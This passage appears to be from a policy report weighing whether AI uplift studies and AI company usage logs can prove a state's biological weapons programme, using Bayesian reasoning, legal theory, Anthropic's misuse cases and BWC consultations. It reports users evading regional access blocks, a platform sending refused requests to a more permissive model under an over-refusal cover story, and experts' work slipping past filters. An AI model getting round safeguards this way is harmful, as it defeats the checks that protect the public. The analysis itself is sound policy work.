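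In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ran into a related difficulty when they applied the British version of the scale to terrorism. They judged it likely that AI-assisted planning would increase both how often terrorists attempt attacks and how often they succeed. But they caution that the scale suits discrete events, and that their "likely" refers only to the direction of a change. A rate that is very likely to rise may rise by almost nothing, so a government that quoted the "likely" without the caution would exaggerate the finding.

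Intelligence judgements can still be unreliable. A research note from the National Intelligence University lists the flawed American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction among those that used confidence language without explaining it. A's government should be as sceptical of its own intelligence agencies' judgement as B will be, but that judgement would at least address the disputed fact.

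### How the United States words its accusations

The U.S. State Department's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), shows what one government puts in a public accusation. The department uses "violation" only where the United States has determined that a state broke an obligation, and "compliance concern" where it suspects a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. It makes no findings solely about what a state might do in future, so even a good forecast that AI will make toxins easier to produce could not become a finding.

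The department defines a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a state's leadership, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents for use or potential use as a weapon. It looks for such things as work on agents or on devices to disperse them, production facilities, military training and plans, and actual or attempted use. Its main findings under the Biological Weapons Convention for 2024 were these:

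- Russia has an offensive programme and is in violation. The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and points to renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad and to gaps in Russia's declarations.
- North Korea has an offensive programme and is in violation.
- Iran's activities raise concerns. The department believes that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research agents for offensive purposes, but does not know whether its leaders have ordered scientists to keep the option of production open.
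- China's military research on toxins raises concerns, and the department lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated its historical programme.

These are one government's conclusions about four rivals, and some of the evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check how well founded they are. But the department ties each conclusion to something about the accused state, such as its institutes, research, declarations or leaders' intentions.

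The entry on China mentions AI briefly. The department writes that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI and machine-learning tools to advance work related to biological weapons. On 22 April 2025, The Washington Times (2025) presented this probable capability as actual use, reporting that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort" and attributing the claim to the department.

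Even in its original form, the sentence is weak evidence against China in particular, because the tools are public and much the same sentence would be true of Belgium.

### What evidence does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, makes it possible to calculate how little. It is simplest with odds, in this case the odds that the accusation is true:

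odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the accusation is true, divided by how probable it is if the accusation is false. For the programme claim, that is

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | B has a programme) / P(evidence | B has no programme)

A ratio above 1 counts against B and a ratio below 1 counts in its favour. At exactly 1, the evidence changes nothing.

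If the probability that B has a programme is 5 percent before A produces any evidence, the odds are 1 to 19. The 5 percent figure is hypothetical but not unreasonable. UNIDIR counts some 25 states that probably had a biological programme in the past century. That is roughly one in eight of today's states, though far fewer had a programme at any one time. The State Department now publicly accuses two states of having one, or about 1 percent of the treaty's members. Five percent might suit a state that is already under some suspicion.

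Now A adds its uplift estimate. The model is publicly available, so B and every other state could use it. A's researchers would have measured the same rise in novices' success, from 5 to 15 percent, whether or not B had a programme. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that B has a programme stays at 5 percent. The ratio would still be 1 if the model raised novices' success from 5 to 90 percent.

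A's ambassador would be wrong to multiply the odds by the risk ratio of 3, which would turn 1 to 19 into 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. The risk ratio compares people who have the model with people who don't. Updating the odds that B is guilty requires the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if B is guilty with how probable it is if B is innocent.

Suppose A instead obtains records of B buying toxin production equipment through front companies. If such records would turn up for 60 percent of states with a programme and 3 percent of states without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.03, or 20. The odds become 20 to 19, and the probability rises from 5 percent to about 51 percent. Even after this large rise, the probability is only a "roughly even chance" on the American scale, because few states had a programme to begin with. If the starting probability had been 1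 percent, the same records would have raised it to about 17 percent.

A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 20 would raise the odds to 400 to 19, a probability of about 95 percent. This calculation is valid only if the two pieces are independent. If both trace back to one informant, A has counted the same evidence twice.

A could object that 5 percent was too low a starting point. If AI makes weapons cheaper to develop, more governments may decide to build them, and the starting probability for a state like B might be 6 or 7 percent. That may be right, but a trial with novices is poor evidence of what governments decide, and the same reasoning also raises the probability that A has a programme.

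The likelihood ratio can move away from 1 when access is unequal. For example, B's defence ministry might pay for a private model trained on toxin production and give it only to one military institute. A state with a programme would be more likely to do that than a state without one, though a state developing antidotes might do it too. An uplift test of that model could strengthen A's case by showing that it helps more with production than with treatment. Most of the evidential weight would still come from the ministry's decision, which is ordinary evidence of a programme.

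### When finding nothing proves less

Uplift research is more clearly relevant where it changes how A should interpret other evidence. Suppose A has searched B for a large production facility, by satellite and by other means, and found none. If such a search would find nothing in 20 percent of states with a programme and 95 percent of states without one (the other 5 percent have some lawful plant that looks suspicious), the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. The probability that B has a programme falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent.

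Now suppose AI lets a programme manage with fewer people, fewer failed batches and less space, so that a guilty state would escape the search 60 percent of the time. The ratio becomes 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, and the probability falls only to about 3 percent.

A's search is still evidence that B is complying, because it leaves the probability that B is cheating at 3 percent, below the original 5 percent. But AI has made the search less informative, so A has less reason for reassurance than it thought when it put the probability at 1 percent. A would be wrong to announce that AI has tripled the probability that B is cheating.

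If programmes no longer need large facilities, finding one is also weaker evidence of guilt, because fewer guilty states will have one. With the same invented numbers, finding a suspicious plant would once have raised the probability of guilt to about 46 percent and would now raise it to about 30 percent.

| Evidence | Probability if B has a programme | Probability if it has none | Likelihood ratio | Result, from 5 percent |
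|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift of a public model | the same | the same | 1 | 5 percent |
| Suspicious purchase records | 0.60 | 0.03 | 20 | 51 percent |
| No large facility found, without AI | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 1.1 percent |
| No large facility found, with AI | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 3.2 percent |
| Large facility found, without AI | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 46 percent |
| Large facility found, with AI | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 30 percent |

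All of this depends on the move from 0.2 to 0.6, which A's estimate does not support. A trial that counts how many novices finish a task contains no information about how much floor space a weapons programme needs. The relevant study would measure how many staff, purchases and failed runs a skilled team saved by using the model.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes experiments in which a robot assembled DNA correctly using scripts written by a language model, and a robotic system that cultured cells about as well as people do. A programme with robots might employ fewer scientists, which would leave fewer potential defectors, but it would also have to buy the robots, which would leave purchase records.

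The starting figure of 0.2 may be too low, since outsiders missed many past programmes until they had ended. The U.S. State Department worries about Iran partly because it has the capacity to produce toxins on demand and so would not need a stockpile, a concern the department does not link to AI. If half of all programmes already escaped a search for large facilities, AI would raise the probability of a programme after a clean search only slightly, from 2.7 to 3.2 percent.

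### From novices to a state's own scientists

Any argument of this kind also depends on the assumption that a state programme's staff would benefit from the model as novices do. No public trial has tested the staff of such a programme.

Chan and colleagues expect state programmes to gain less in relative terms, because their capabilities are already high. They add that a modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. Uplift may not fall steadily as expertise rises. They suggest that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers, while experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help when something goes wrong. They therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user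 and not to extrapolate from one group to others.

Trying to extrapolate shows why. Suppose a trained team in B completes the toxin workflow 80 percent of the time without AI. A's trial could yield at least three predictions for the same team with the model:

- Tripling the success rate, as happened with the novices, gives 240 percent, which is impossible.
- Adding the novices' 10 percentage points gives 90 percent.
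- Multiplying the odds by the novices' odds ratio of 3.4 gives about 93 percent.

Nothing in the trial favours one of the possible answers over the other, and the true one might be 81 percent.

A state can also try again after a failure. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. If the model raises the success rate per attempt to 90 percent, the chance over two attempts rises to 99 percent. The difference the model makes therefore shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3, and the model mostly saves the state time and materials.

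Attempts are not always independent, however. A team that has misunderstood the method may fail the same way every time, and good advice could then help a great deal. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1 percent. They warn that a good score on such a test does not establish an ability to carry out a whole experiment. But this result and Anthropic's small trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with a model than without one both suggest that experts still have something to gain.

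A state can also modify a model in ways that trial participants cannot. Chan and colleagues describe a study of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded viruses that infect people from its training data. Other researchers trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. A state with good engineers could presumably do the same and more, so a trial of the public version might understate the uplift available to the state's scientists.

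A's estimate from novices may therefore be too high or too low for a state programme. Even an accurate estimate would not support the programme claim. If a public model helps B's scientists, it also helps everyone else's, so the likelihood ratio is still 1.

### Bare statistics in legal theory

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over whether a court may find against someone on statistics alone. In a standard example, a thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten of them bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was there, with no other evidence that he gatecrashed. The probability that he did is 99 percent. Most people still feel that a court should not rule against him, although they would accept a video recording that was no more reliable. According to *Sense and “Sensitivity”* (Enoch and Fisher, 2015), courts often treat statistical evidence as inadmissible even when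 it is as probative as evidence about the individual.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tries to identify what is missing in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In her example, a cab runs Mrs Smith off the road at night. Red Cab owns 60 percent of the town's cabs, so the probability that one of its cabs did it is 60 percent, and a civil court normally requires only more than 50 percent. Thomson suspects that people want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. The company's share of the town's cabs neither explains the accident nor results from it.

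Thomson counts some statistics as evidence about an employer. If the racial composition of the employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. She admits that it is very hard to explain why a causal connection should matter so much. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on her article, her answer is that a verdict should not be right merely by luck.

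Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, replace causation with a condition they call Sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. They compare two people who correctly believe that they have lost a lottery. One knows only the odds, and would have believed the same thing even if their ticket had won. The other has read the results in the newspaper, and would have read something different if they had won. A court that relies on the number of gatecrashers to rule against John is in the first person's position. If John had paid for entry, 990 other people would still have gatecrashed, and the court would still have ruled against him.

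Enoch and colleagues explain the intuition but deny that courts should care about it for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. In one system, courts convict only on evidence that amounts to knowledge. In the other, courts don't require knowledge but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. They instead defend the law's suspicion of statistics by appealing to incentives. In treaty terms, if B would face the same finding whether it complied or not, it would gain nothing by complying.

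Others dispute parts of this. The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that the condition that matters is Safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their account against Pardo and repeat their doubts that theories of knowledge should settle legal policy. The law review article *Statistical Evidence* (2022) also argues that worries about knowledge, as opposed to accuracy, do not neatly imply that statistics are insufficient. Practice varies too. A Michigan appeals court once ruled against the hire company Hertz over damage by a yellow truck with its logo because Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks.

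That serious people think bare statistics can be enough doesn't help A. All of these puzzles start from a high probability that the defendant did it, such as 99 percent for John, and the dispute is over whether a high probability is sufficient. A's estimate leaves the probability of a programme at 5 percent, so even someone who would rule against John has no reason to rule against B.

The estimate also fails the tests that the sceptics propose. B's programme, if it exists, neither caused A's novices to succeed nor resulted from their success, and A would have presented the same figures if B were innocent. Statistics about B's own behaviour could be much better evidence. If B imported ten times as much growth medium for toxin-producing bacteria as its vaccine and food industries could use, a hidden programme would explain the surplus, and without one the surplus would probably not exist. By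 Thomson's standard, those import figures would be evidence about B, just as the hiring figures are evidence about the employer.

A can take precautions based on its estimate without proving a breach or accusing anyone. Enoch and colleagues point out that a deli's poor record is reason enough to avoid its sandwiches, even if one can't prove that today's are bad. By the same reasoning, A could buy antitoxins, tighten its own controls on laboratory supplies or ask B's regulators what they know about the model.

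### General and specific causation

Toxic injury lawsuits are a more promising precedent for A, because courts do use population studies in them to decide one person's claim. Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease in people) from specific causation (whether it caused this claimant's disease). A study of thousands of workers can establish general causation, but it cannot identify which of the sick workers would have fallen ill anyway.

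Some courts get from one to the other by asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk. Suppose 5 in 100 unexposed people develop a disease, compared with 15 in 100 exposed people. Of the 15, about 5 would have become ill regardless, so for any one of them, with nothing else to go on, the probability that the exposure was responsible is 10/15, or 67 percent. With RR as the risk ratio, the general formula is

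probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

This passes 50 percent when RR passes 2, so a doubling of risk matters in civil courts that decide on the balance of probabilities. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, families blamed a morning sickness drug for birth defects. In 1995 an American appeals court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, and the families lost.

A's figures are the same 5 and 15 percent, so A can say that its model passes the test. If an untrained person in B used the model and completed the workflow, the probability that they would have failed without it would be about 67 percent. The published evidence is weaker. Active Site's pooled risk ratio of 1.42 gives a probability of about 30 percent, and the top of its range, 2.62, gives 62 percent.

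Those percentages assume that the person resembles the trial's participants, and even then they may be too low, because the formula counts only the extra successes. It leaves out people whom the model only made faster, such as Active Site's participants who succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. It also misses some successes if the model misled other people, as it apparently did with bad advice on DNA pieces in the same trial. If 2 of the 5 people who would have succeeded alone fail because of the model, then 12 of the 15 successes are due to it, rather than 10.

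The analogy with the programme claim fails at an earlier point, because the existence of the toxin is itself in dispute. In a toxic injury case the claimant is visibly ill, both sides usually agree on what the illness is, and the formula is used to estimate its probable cause. A would be like a claimant who proves that a chemical causes cancer and asks the court to infer that he has cancer. A risk ratio of 3, or even 300, cannot establish that anyone in B made the toxin.

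The parties do not match either. In a toxic injury case, the defendant typically made or supplied the harmful substance, and the closest equivalent here is the company that released the model. The analogy therefore fits the prevention claim better, because that claim is about B allowing the release. It would fit best if someone in B had already used the model to make a toxin. For the programme claim, A would first have to prove that people working for B had made a toxin, which corresponds to the illness, and that they had used the model to make it, which corresponds to the exposure.

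## AI company records of particular users as evidence

To prove that people working for State B had used a model to make a toxin, State A would want to see what they had typed into it. The company that runs the model may have kept a copy. When a developer offers a model over the internet, it can log the text of each request, the time, the account and the network address. It can't do this for an open-weight model such as Reflection AI's Beam, which people run on their own machines.

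Unlike uplift estimates, an AI company's usage records concern particular people. A request for help with a toxin workflow from an account at one of the accused state's military institutes is presumably more likely if the state has a weapons programme than if it has none, though perhaps only slightly. The results of an uplift study on novices are equally likely either way. Usage records can identify people, institutions, funders and occasionally materials, so they are much closer to being evidence of a programme. They are worse evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how the same user would have done without the model.

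### The Anthropic cases

Few such records are public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used the company's Claude models for work that could support biological weapons development. To the company's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

| Research | What the company saw | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
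| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A blocked request for help with a grant application, and later some editing of research write-ups | The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute |
| Bird flu | Thousands of messages over several weeks, on planning experiments and analysing data | None stated, though the researcher seemed to work at a credible institution |
| Relatives of the smallpox virus | A complete grant application, which one user drafted in about an hour | A state-associated laboratory for infectious diseases |
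| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and software for designing new molecules, with medicines as the stated goal | A state-supported research programme |
| Other toxins | Redesign of toxins by computer, and quarterly progress reports | A national public research programme |

The users had evaded controls that block people in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company banned the accounts it found, and in the chikungunya case it also gave its findings to government authorities and other AI developers.

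Anthropic reports both observations and inferences. It saw write-ups of the chikungunya research and inferred that the project had gone further than a funding proposal. In the bird flu case, it saw the labels on research data and inferred that the group probably had the virus itself. That inference would matter a great deal in a dispute, because holding a virus for a hostile purpose is itself a breach. But the company also writes that all its evidence points to a research plan "in its very early phases", which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the case is evidence of active laboratory programmes.

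The links to states are also weaker than they look in the table. The company learned about the state support for the venom research from what the user had told Claude, and users do not always tell Claude the truth. In the report's section on conventional weapons, one user posed as a US defence manufacturer, but Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese one. A group of Russian drone developers claimed to have funding from their defence ministry, which the company could not verify. A log is good evidence of what a user typed but much weaker evidence that it is true. Grant applications call for particular caution because applicants have a strong incentive to make their plans and facilities sound impressive.

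Anthropic calls the users working scientists and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It takes the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" are associated with significant research of possible military use and that the people doing this research routinely evade the company's controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but that a military institution's involvement was concerning.

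The cases also do not show much uplift. The company judged that Claude had given the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help, because its safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models. In the two toxin cases, the filters let most of the work through. The company had designed the filters to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds.

### Thirty-five research efforts

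Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", and some with notable potential for both peaceful and hostile use. It did not say how many had such potential.

Anthropic said that most of the roughly 35 research efforts it identified in a month were ordinary, but a reader of the news coverage could easily miss this. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips's report for CNN, described them as efforts "with potentially concerning activity". An ambassador who relied on that report could tell a treaty meeting that the company had caught 35 suspicious projects in a month.

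Even the correct figure is hard to use, because the review had no control group. The company looked only at institutions in states it regards as adversaries. A similar review of military laboratories in the United States or France would probably also find virologists doing work that someone could misuse, since armies everywhere worry about infectious disease.

### Weapons developers or working scientists

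Experts interpreted the five cases very differently. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, thought they showed state-sponsored weapons developers at work. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, says it is impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

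Weber's reading has some support. One project was bound for a military institute, others had state backing, and the users hid their locations. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. A scientist's sincere belief that a project is peaceful therefore does not establish what the state intends to do with it.

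The Biopreparat comparison is a good reason not to treat innocent-looking logs as proof of innocence, but it does not justify treating them as signs of guilt. If A counts hostile language in a log against the accused state, and also counts peaceful language against it because clever programmes hide their purpose, then nothing in the log could help the accused and A learns nothing useful by reading it.

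Koblentz points out that all the pathogens in question circulate naturally somewhere in the world and threaten public health there, so studying them is not suspicious by itself. He does not find a military affiliation decisive either, because the US military studies infectious diseases that could affect its own troops. According to Gounder, he would want to know

- what else the researcher has published and is interested in;
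- what the institution is and whom it is affiliated with;
- who pays for the work;
- whether there is other evidence that the country has an active biological weapons programme.

The company's logs contain parts of the first three, but much of the rest would have to come from other sources. The fourth is what a programme claim has to prove. Koblentz has the stronger argument on the public record. Weber could still be right about one or more of the cases, and governments that received the unpublished details can judge that better.

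### Concealment as a warning sign

Several of the users reached Claude through false accounts, intermediaries or virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Koblentz told Gounder that this could reflect a wish to keep the work secret, which can indicate a weapons programme, but could equally reflect scientists trying to get the best tools for their research and careers. Another expert, who asked to remain anonymous, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting round a block to obtain the help that their American and European colleagues already have.

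Getting around an AI company's regional restrictions is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many researchers do it for ordinary work. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, used word patterns typical of ChatGPT to estimate that about 12.6 percent of scientific preprints were written with its help by August 2023. The share was higher in countries where OpenAI barred access, such as China and Russia. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 academic papers whose authors had used unofficial resellers of AI models. Most of these authors worked in places where developers restrict access, such as China, and 116 of the papers had passed peer review. The study does not treat using a reseller as misconduct by itself.

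In a country where a developer offers no service, anyone who deliberately uses its model has to evade the block, whether they are designing a weapon or a painkiller. Among users from such a country, evasion is therefore very weak evidence of weapons work, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Some people whose requests appear in the logs may not have tried to evade access restrictions. Anthropic reports that over ten days the Chinese developer Moonshot forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. One of these customers, probably someone affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage. An investigator who saw only that the request came through a false account in Singapore could wrongly conclude that this person had made a great effort to reach an American model.

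Hiding the content of the work is more informative than hiding a location. In the last of the five cases, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. This is odd enough to need an explanation. The researcher might have been protecting a weapons project or an unpublished discovery, or following a secrecy rule for defensive research. In the chikungunya case, the people running the access platform used a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. They told Claude this was a fix for excessive refusals, which might have been a cover story, but honest virologists could also complain about such refusals.

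Koblentz's interest in publications suggests separating these explanations by checking whether the user published the work. A virologist who evades a regional block and then publishes the results under her own name hid her location from the company's billing system, but not her research. If she also disguised the subject and published nothing for five years, she hid the research from everyone.

### A precedent from Iraq

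Company records have helped expose a biological weapons programme before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and dismantle Iraq's prohibited weapons. Iraq at first denied ever having had an offensive biological programme, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to account for all the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired, and this strengthened its suspicion that a factory called Al Hakam had produced biological warfare agents.

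That December, UNSCOM asked several governments what they knew about sales of biological materials to Baghdad. Israel supplied copies of documents showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth media in the 1980s, according to intelligence experts cited by JTA, a Jewish news agency. Hospitals also use growth media, so the sales alone proved nothing, but inspectors could compare the paperwork with the stock. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts Iraq's imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes and the unused stock found by the monitoring team at 22 tonnes. Iraq then had to explain what had happened to the other 20.

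A chat log is mainly useful as a lead to something inspectors could check, such as a freezer, an animal laboratory or an equipment order, because it describes no stock that they can weigh. UN inspectors from UNSCOM could visit sites in Iraq without notice, but no one has that power under the Biological Weapons Convention. Even with that power, UNSCOM warned in its April 1995 report that no single element of its monitoring would be enough by itself.

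### From a company's files to a treaty body

Suppose a foreign developer discovers that someone at a military institute in B has asked its model for help with the toxin workflow. The developer cannot complain to a treaty body, because the procedures under both conventions belong to states. A would have to adopt the records as part of its own case. (In the original test case the developer is a company in B, and A would have even more trouble, since it would be asking B's own company for evidence against B.)

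If State A adopts the records, it makes an accusation that the company itself may have declined to make. State A might prefer to give the records to its intelligence agencies and present what they find. It also cannot count on getting any records. Gounder notes that no American law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught the requests or to publish what it found.

A would also have to check whether Anthropic's concern was based partly on A's own assessments. Anthropic was concerned about the venom research partly because "international compliance assessments" had raised concerns about that class of toxins in that location. If A had written one of those assessments, it could not fairly present the company's concern as independent confirmation.

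Anthropic withheld the institutions and countries in its biological cases because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. This was evidently a deliberate choice, since the company named China, Russia and Yemen in its conventional weapons cases. The choice is a decent one, but a consultation requires a named country. Anthropic could identify the country and institute to A in confidence, and A could then name them in its complaint while withholding the scientists' names. B could still work out who the scientists were, perhaps quickly, and they might suffer for it.

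A chat log is harder to authenticate than a letter. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined documents about a supposed uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), whose own thesis about Iran is contested, recounts that the agency compared their form, format, contents and signature with other correspondence and concluded that they were fabrications. A chat log has no signature or letterhead, and the company that vouches for it also controls the computers that store it. B could reasonably ask for payment records, login data and an outside examination of the company's systems. The best test would be whether the log matches something the company could not have written, such as the version of a grant application that a funding agency received.

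B could also dispute who was using an account. The account behind the smallpox-family application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within a few days. Parts of the record may also be missing. In the chikungunya case, nobody kept the content of the conversations because the platform used a service with zero data retention. If A relied instead on a scientist's own files, it could not be sure which model had answered. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of whether they were the models advertised.

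The IAEA counted agreement between sources in favour of a set of documents about Iran's alleged nuclear weapons work. The news agency IPS, which disputes the documents, quotes the IAEA as finding them detailed, generally consistent and apparently from "multiple sources over different periods of time". One AI company's logs would be only a single source. A second developer's records of the same user would help, and they might well exist, because the chikungunya platform sent some of its requests to a competing developer.

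The dispute over the Iranian documents also shows that an accused state that is refused copies of the evidence can complain about the procedure as well as the charge. Iran denied the activities and asked for originals or copies. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, the head of the IAEA called on the states that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them. He also told Iran to explain which parts were accurate and which it thought were fabricated. According to Iran's account, reproduced in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, the agency showed it electronic versions but could not hand over copies because the United States had refused permission.

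B would surely question the company's motives too. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it released its report. Two days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and calling for continued limits on chip sales to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering". The ministry was responding to the essay, not the biological cases, but an accused state could say the same about a company's logs. None of this shows that Anthropic invented anything, and a company about to sell shares has little to gain from telling investors that military virologists use its product. But a sceptical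 government would want someone other than the company to have checked the data.

B's most convincing reply would be to open the laboratory's funding file, notebooks and publications, roughly what Koblentz asked for. B can do this only if A identifies the laboratory.

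## Consultations under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention

A consultation under Article V of the BWC is the obvious place for State A to name the laboratory or show other governments its uplift estimate. States have held only two formal consultations, in 1997 and 2022. At both, the accuser could submit almost any evidence it chose, no one was responsible for checking it, and the meeting ended without a finding.

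### How the procedure works

UNIDIR reads the duty to consult on "any problems" as covering the preamble and every article of the treaty. A state can therefore raise a concern without alleging a breach, and it can start with a private conversation. The United States raised the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk privately with the Soviet Union, with limited success.

The article does not mention a meeting of all the parties. States acknowledged the right to request one at a review conference in 1986. They agreed at the same time that any party may ask for "specialized assistance", meaning help from outside experts, without risking a veto in the Security Council. In 1991 they added a timetable, and the two meetings held since then have filled in the rest:

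1. A state asks one of the treaty's depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to convene a meeting.
2. Within 30 days, interested states meet informally to settle dates and procedure.
3. Within 60 days of the request, the formal meeting opens.
4. The accuser presents its case, the accused state replies, and other states comment.
5. The participants try to agree on a report.

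The meeting has no investigators, rules of evidence or standard of proof. Nobody can enter a laboratory, compel a witness or demand an original document, so states hear only what each delegation chooses to bring. In practice the report needs consensus, which means the accused state, as a participant, can block any conclusion against it.

States that attend a consultative meeting share its cost, and the UN requires the money to be available before the meeting takes place, but UNIDIR pointed out in 2022 that no budget existed. It was also unclear who would chair the meeting, or how specialised assistance would work if anyone asked for it.

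### Cuba's complaint about a crop pest

In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, over Cuban territory. The United States called the charge "outrageous". Cuba asked Russia, as a depositary, to convene the parties, and they met formally from 25 to 27 August with the British ambassador Ian Soutar as chair.

Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present their evidence in their dispute about insects. Both then expanded on their statements, and other states joined the discussion. Some delegations felt that this was enough to satisfy Article V, but others wanted more time to clear up ambiguities. The meeting therefore gave all parties a month to send written observations, including from their own technical experts, and invited Cuba and the United States to comment on them.

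Thirteen parties sent observations. Several thought that Cuba had not substantiated the allegation, or that no causal link existed between the alleged release and the pest. Others remained unconvinced or found it hard to draw conclusions in the time available. After a six-month process, the final report attributed the lack of a definitive conclusion to "the technical complexity of the subject" and "the passage of time".

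Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Cuba's evidence was poor or the review was superficial. According to Think Global Health, the consultation produced one report on procedure and another on substance, but only the procedural one was officially published, and the statements, evidence and rebuttals stayed private. Cuba chose not to ask for specialised assistance, for example from the UN's food and agriculture or meteorological agencies, and did not take the complaint any further.

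UNIDIR regards the 1997 consultation as a procedural success because both governments were able to present their views and the month for written observations was useful. That is fair if the purpose was to let two hostile states talk, but the consultation failed to establish where the insects came from.

Cuba alleged a particular act by a particular state, so technical experts could examine whether it had happened. Such experts could also discuss many details of State A's uplift estimate, such as the number of participants and the choice of baseline. But even if thirteen governments agreed on all of those details, they would have learned nothing about what State B keeps in its laboratories.

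### What Russia submitted in 2022

After invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russia took over several biological research facilities and said it had recovered documents there. It alleged that the United States was sponsoring prohibited work in Ukraine. *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation* (2023) describes a dossier that Russia took to the Security Council three times before the end of May and that eventually ran to more than 300 pages.

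Russia turned to the convention's own procedure only after taking its allegations to the UN Security Council. It sent questions to the United States on 13 June, and on 29 June it requested a formal meeting. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing paper on the meeting, calls this a "reversed logic", because states usually consult one another before they escalate to the Council.

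Both meetings narrowly met the 1991 timetable. The informal meeting took place 28 days after the request. The formal meeting opened on 26 August, 58 days after the request, and then adjourned until 5 September. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), 89 states parties attended. They met in private, with no broadcast or summary records, although any state could publish its own papers.

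Some of what Russia submitted was programme evidence. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) cites

- a 2005 agreement between the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry, under which Ukraine would store dangerous pathogens in central laboratories and send strains to the United States on request;
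- a 2018 assistance plan that, by Russia's account, paid for work at 30 facilities of Ukraine's defence ministry;
- papers on projects by an American contractor, Black & Veatch, including studies of tick-borne encephalitis, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever and hantaviruses;
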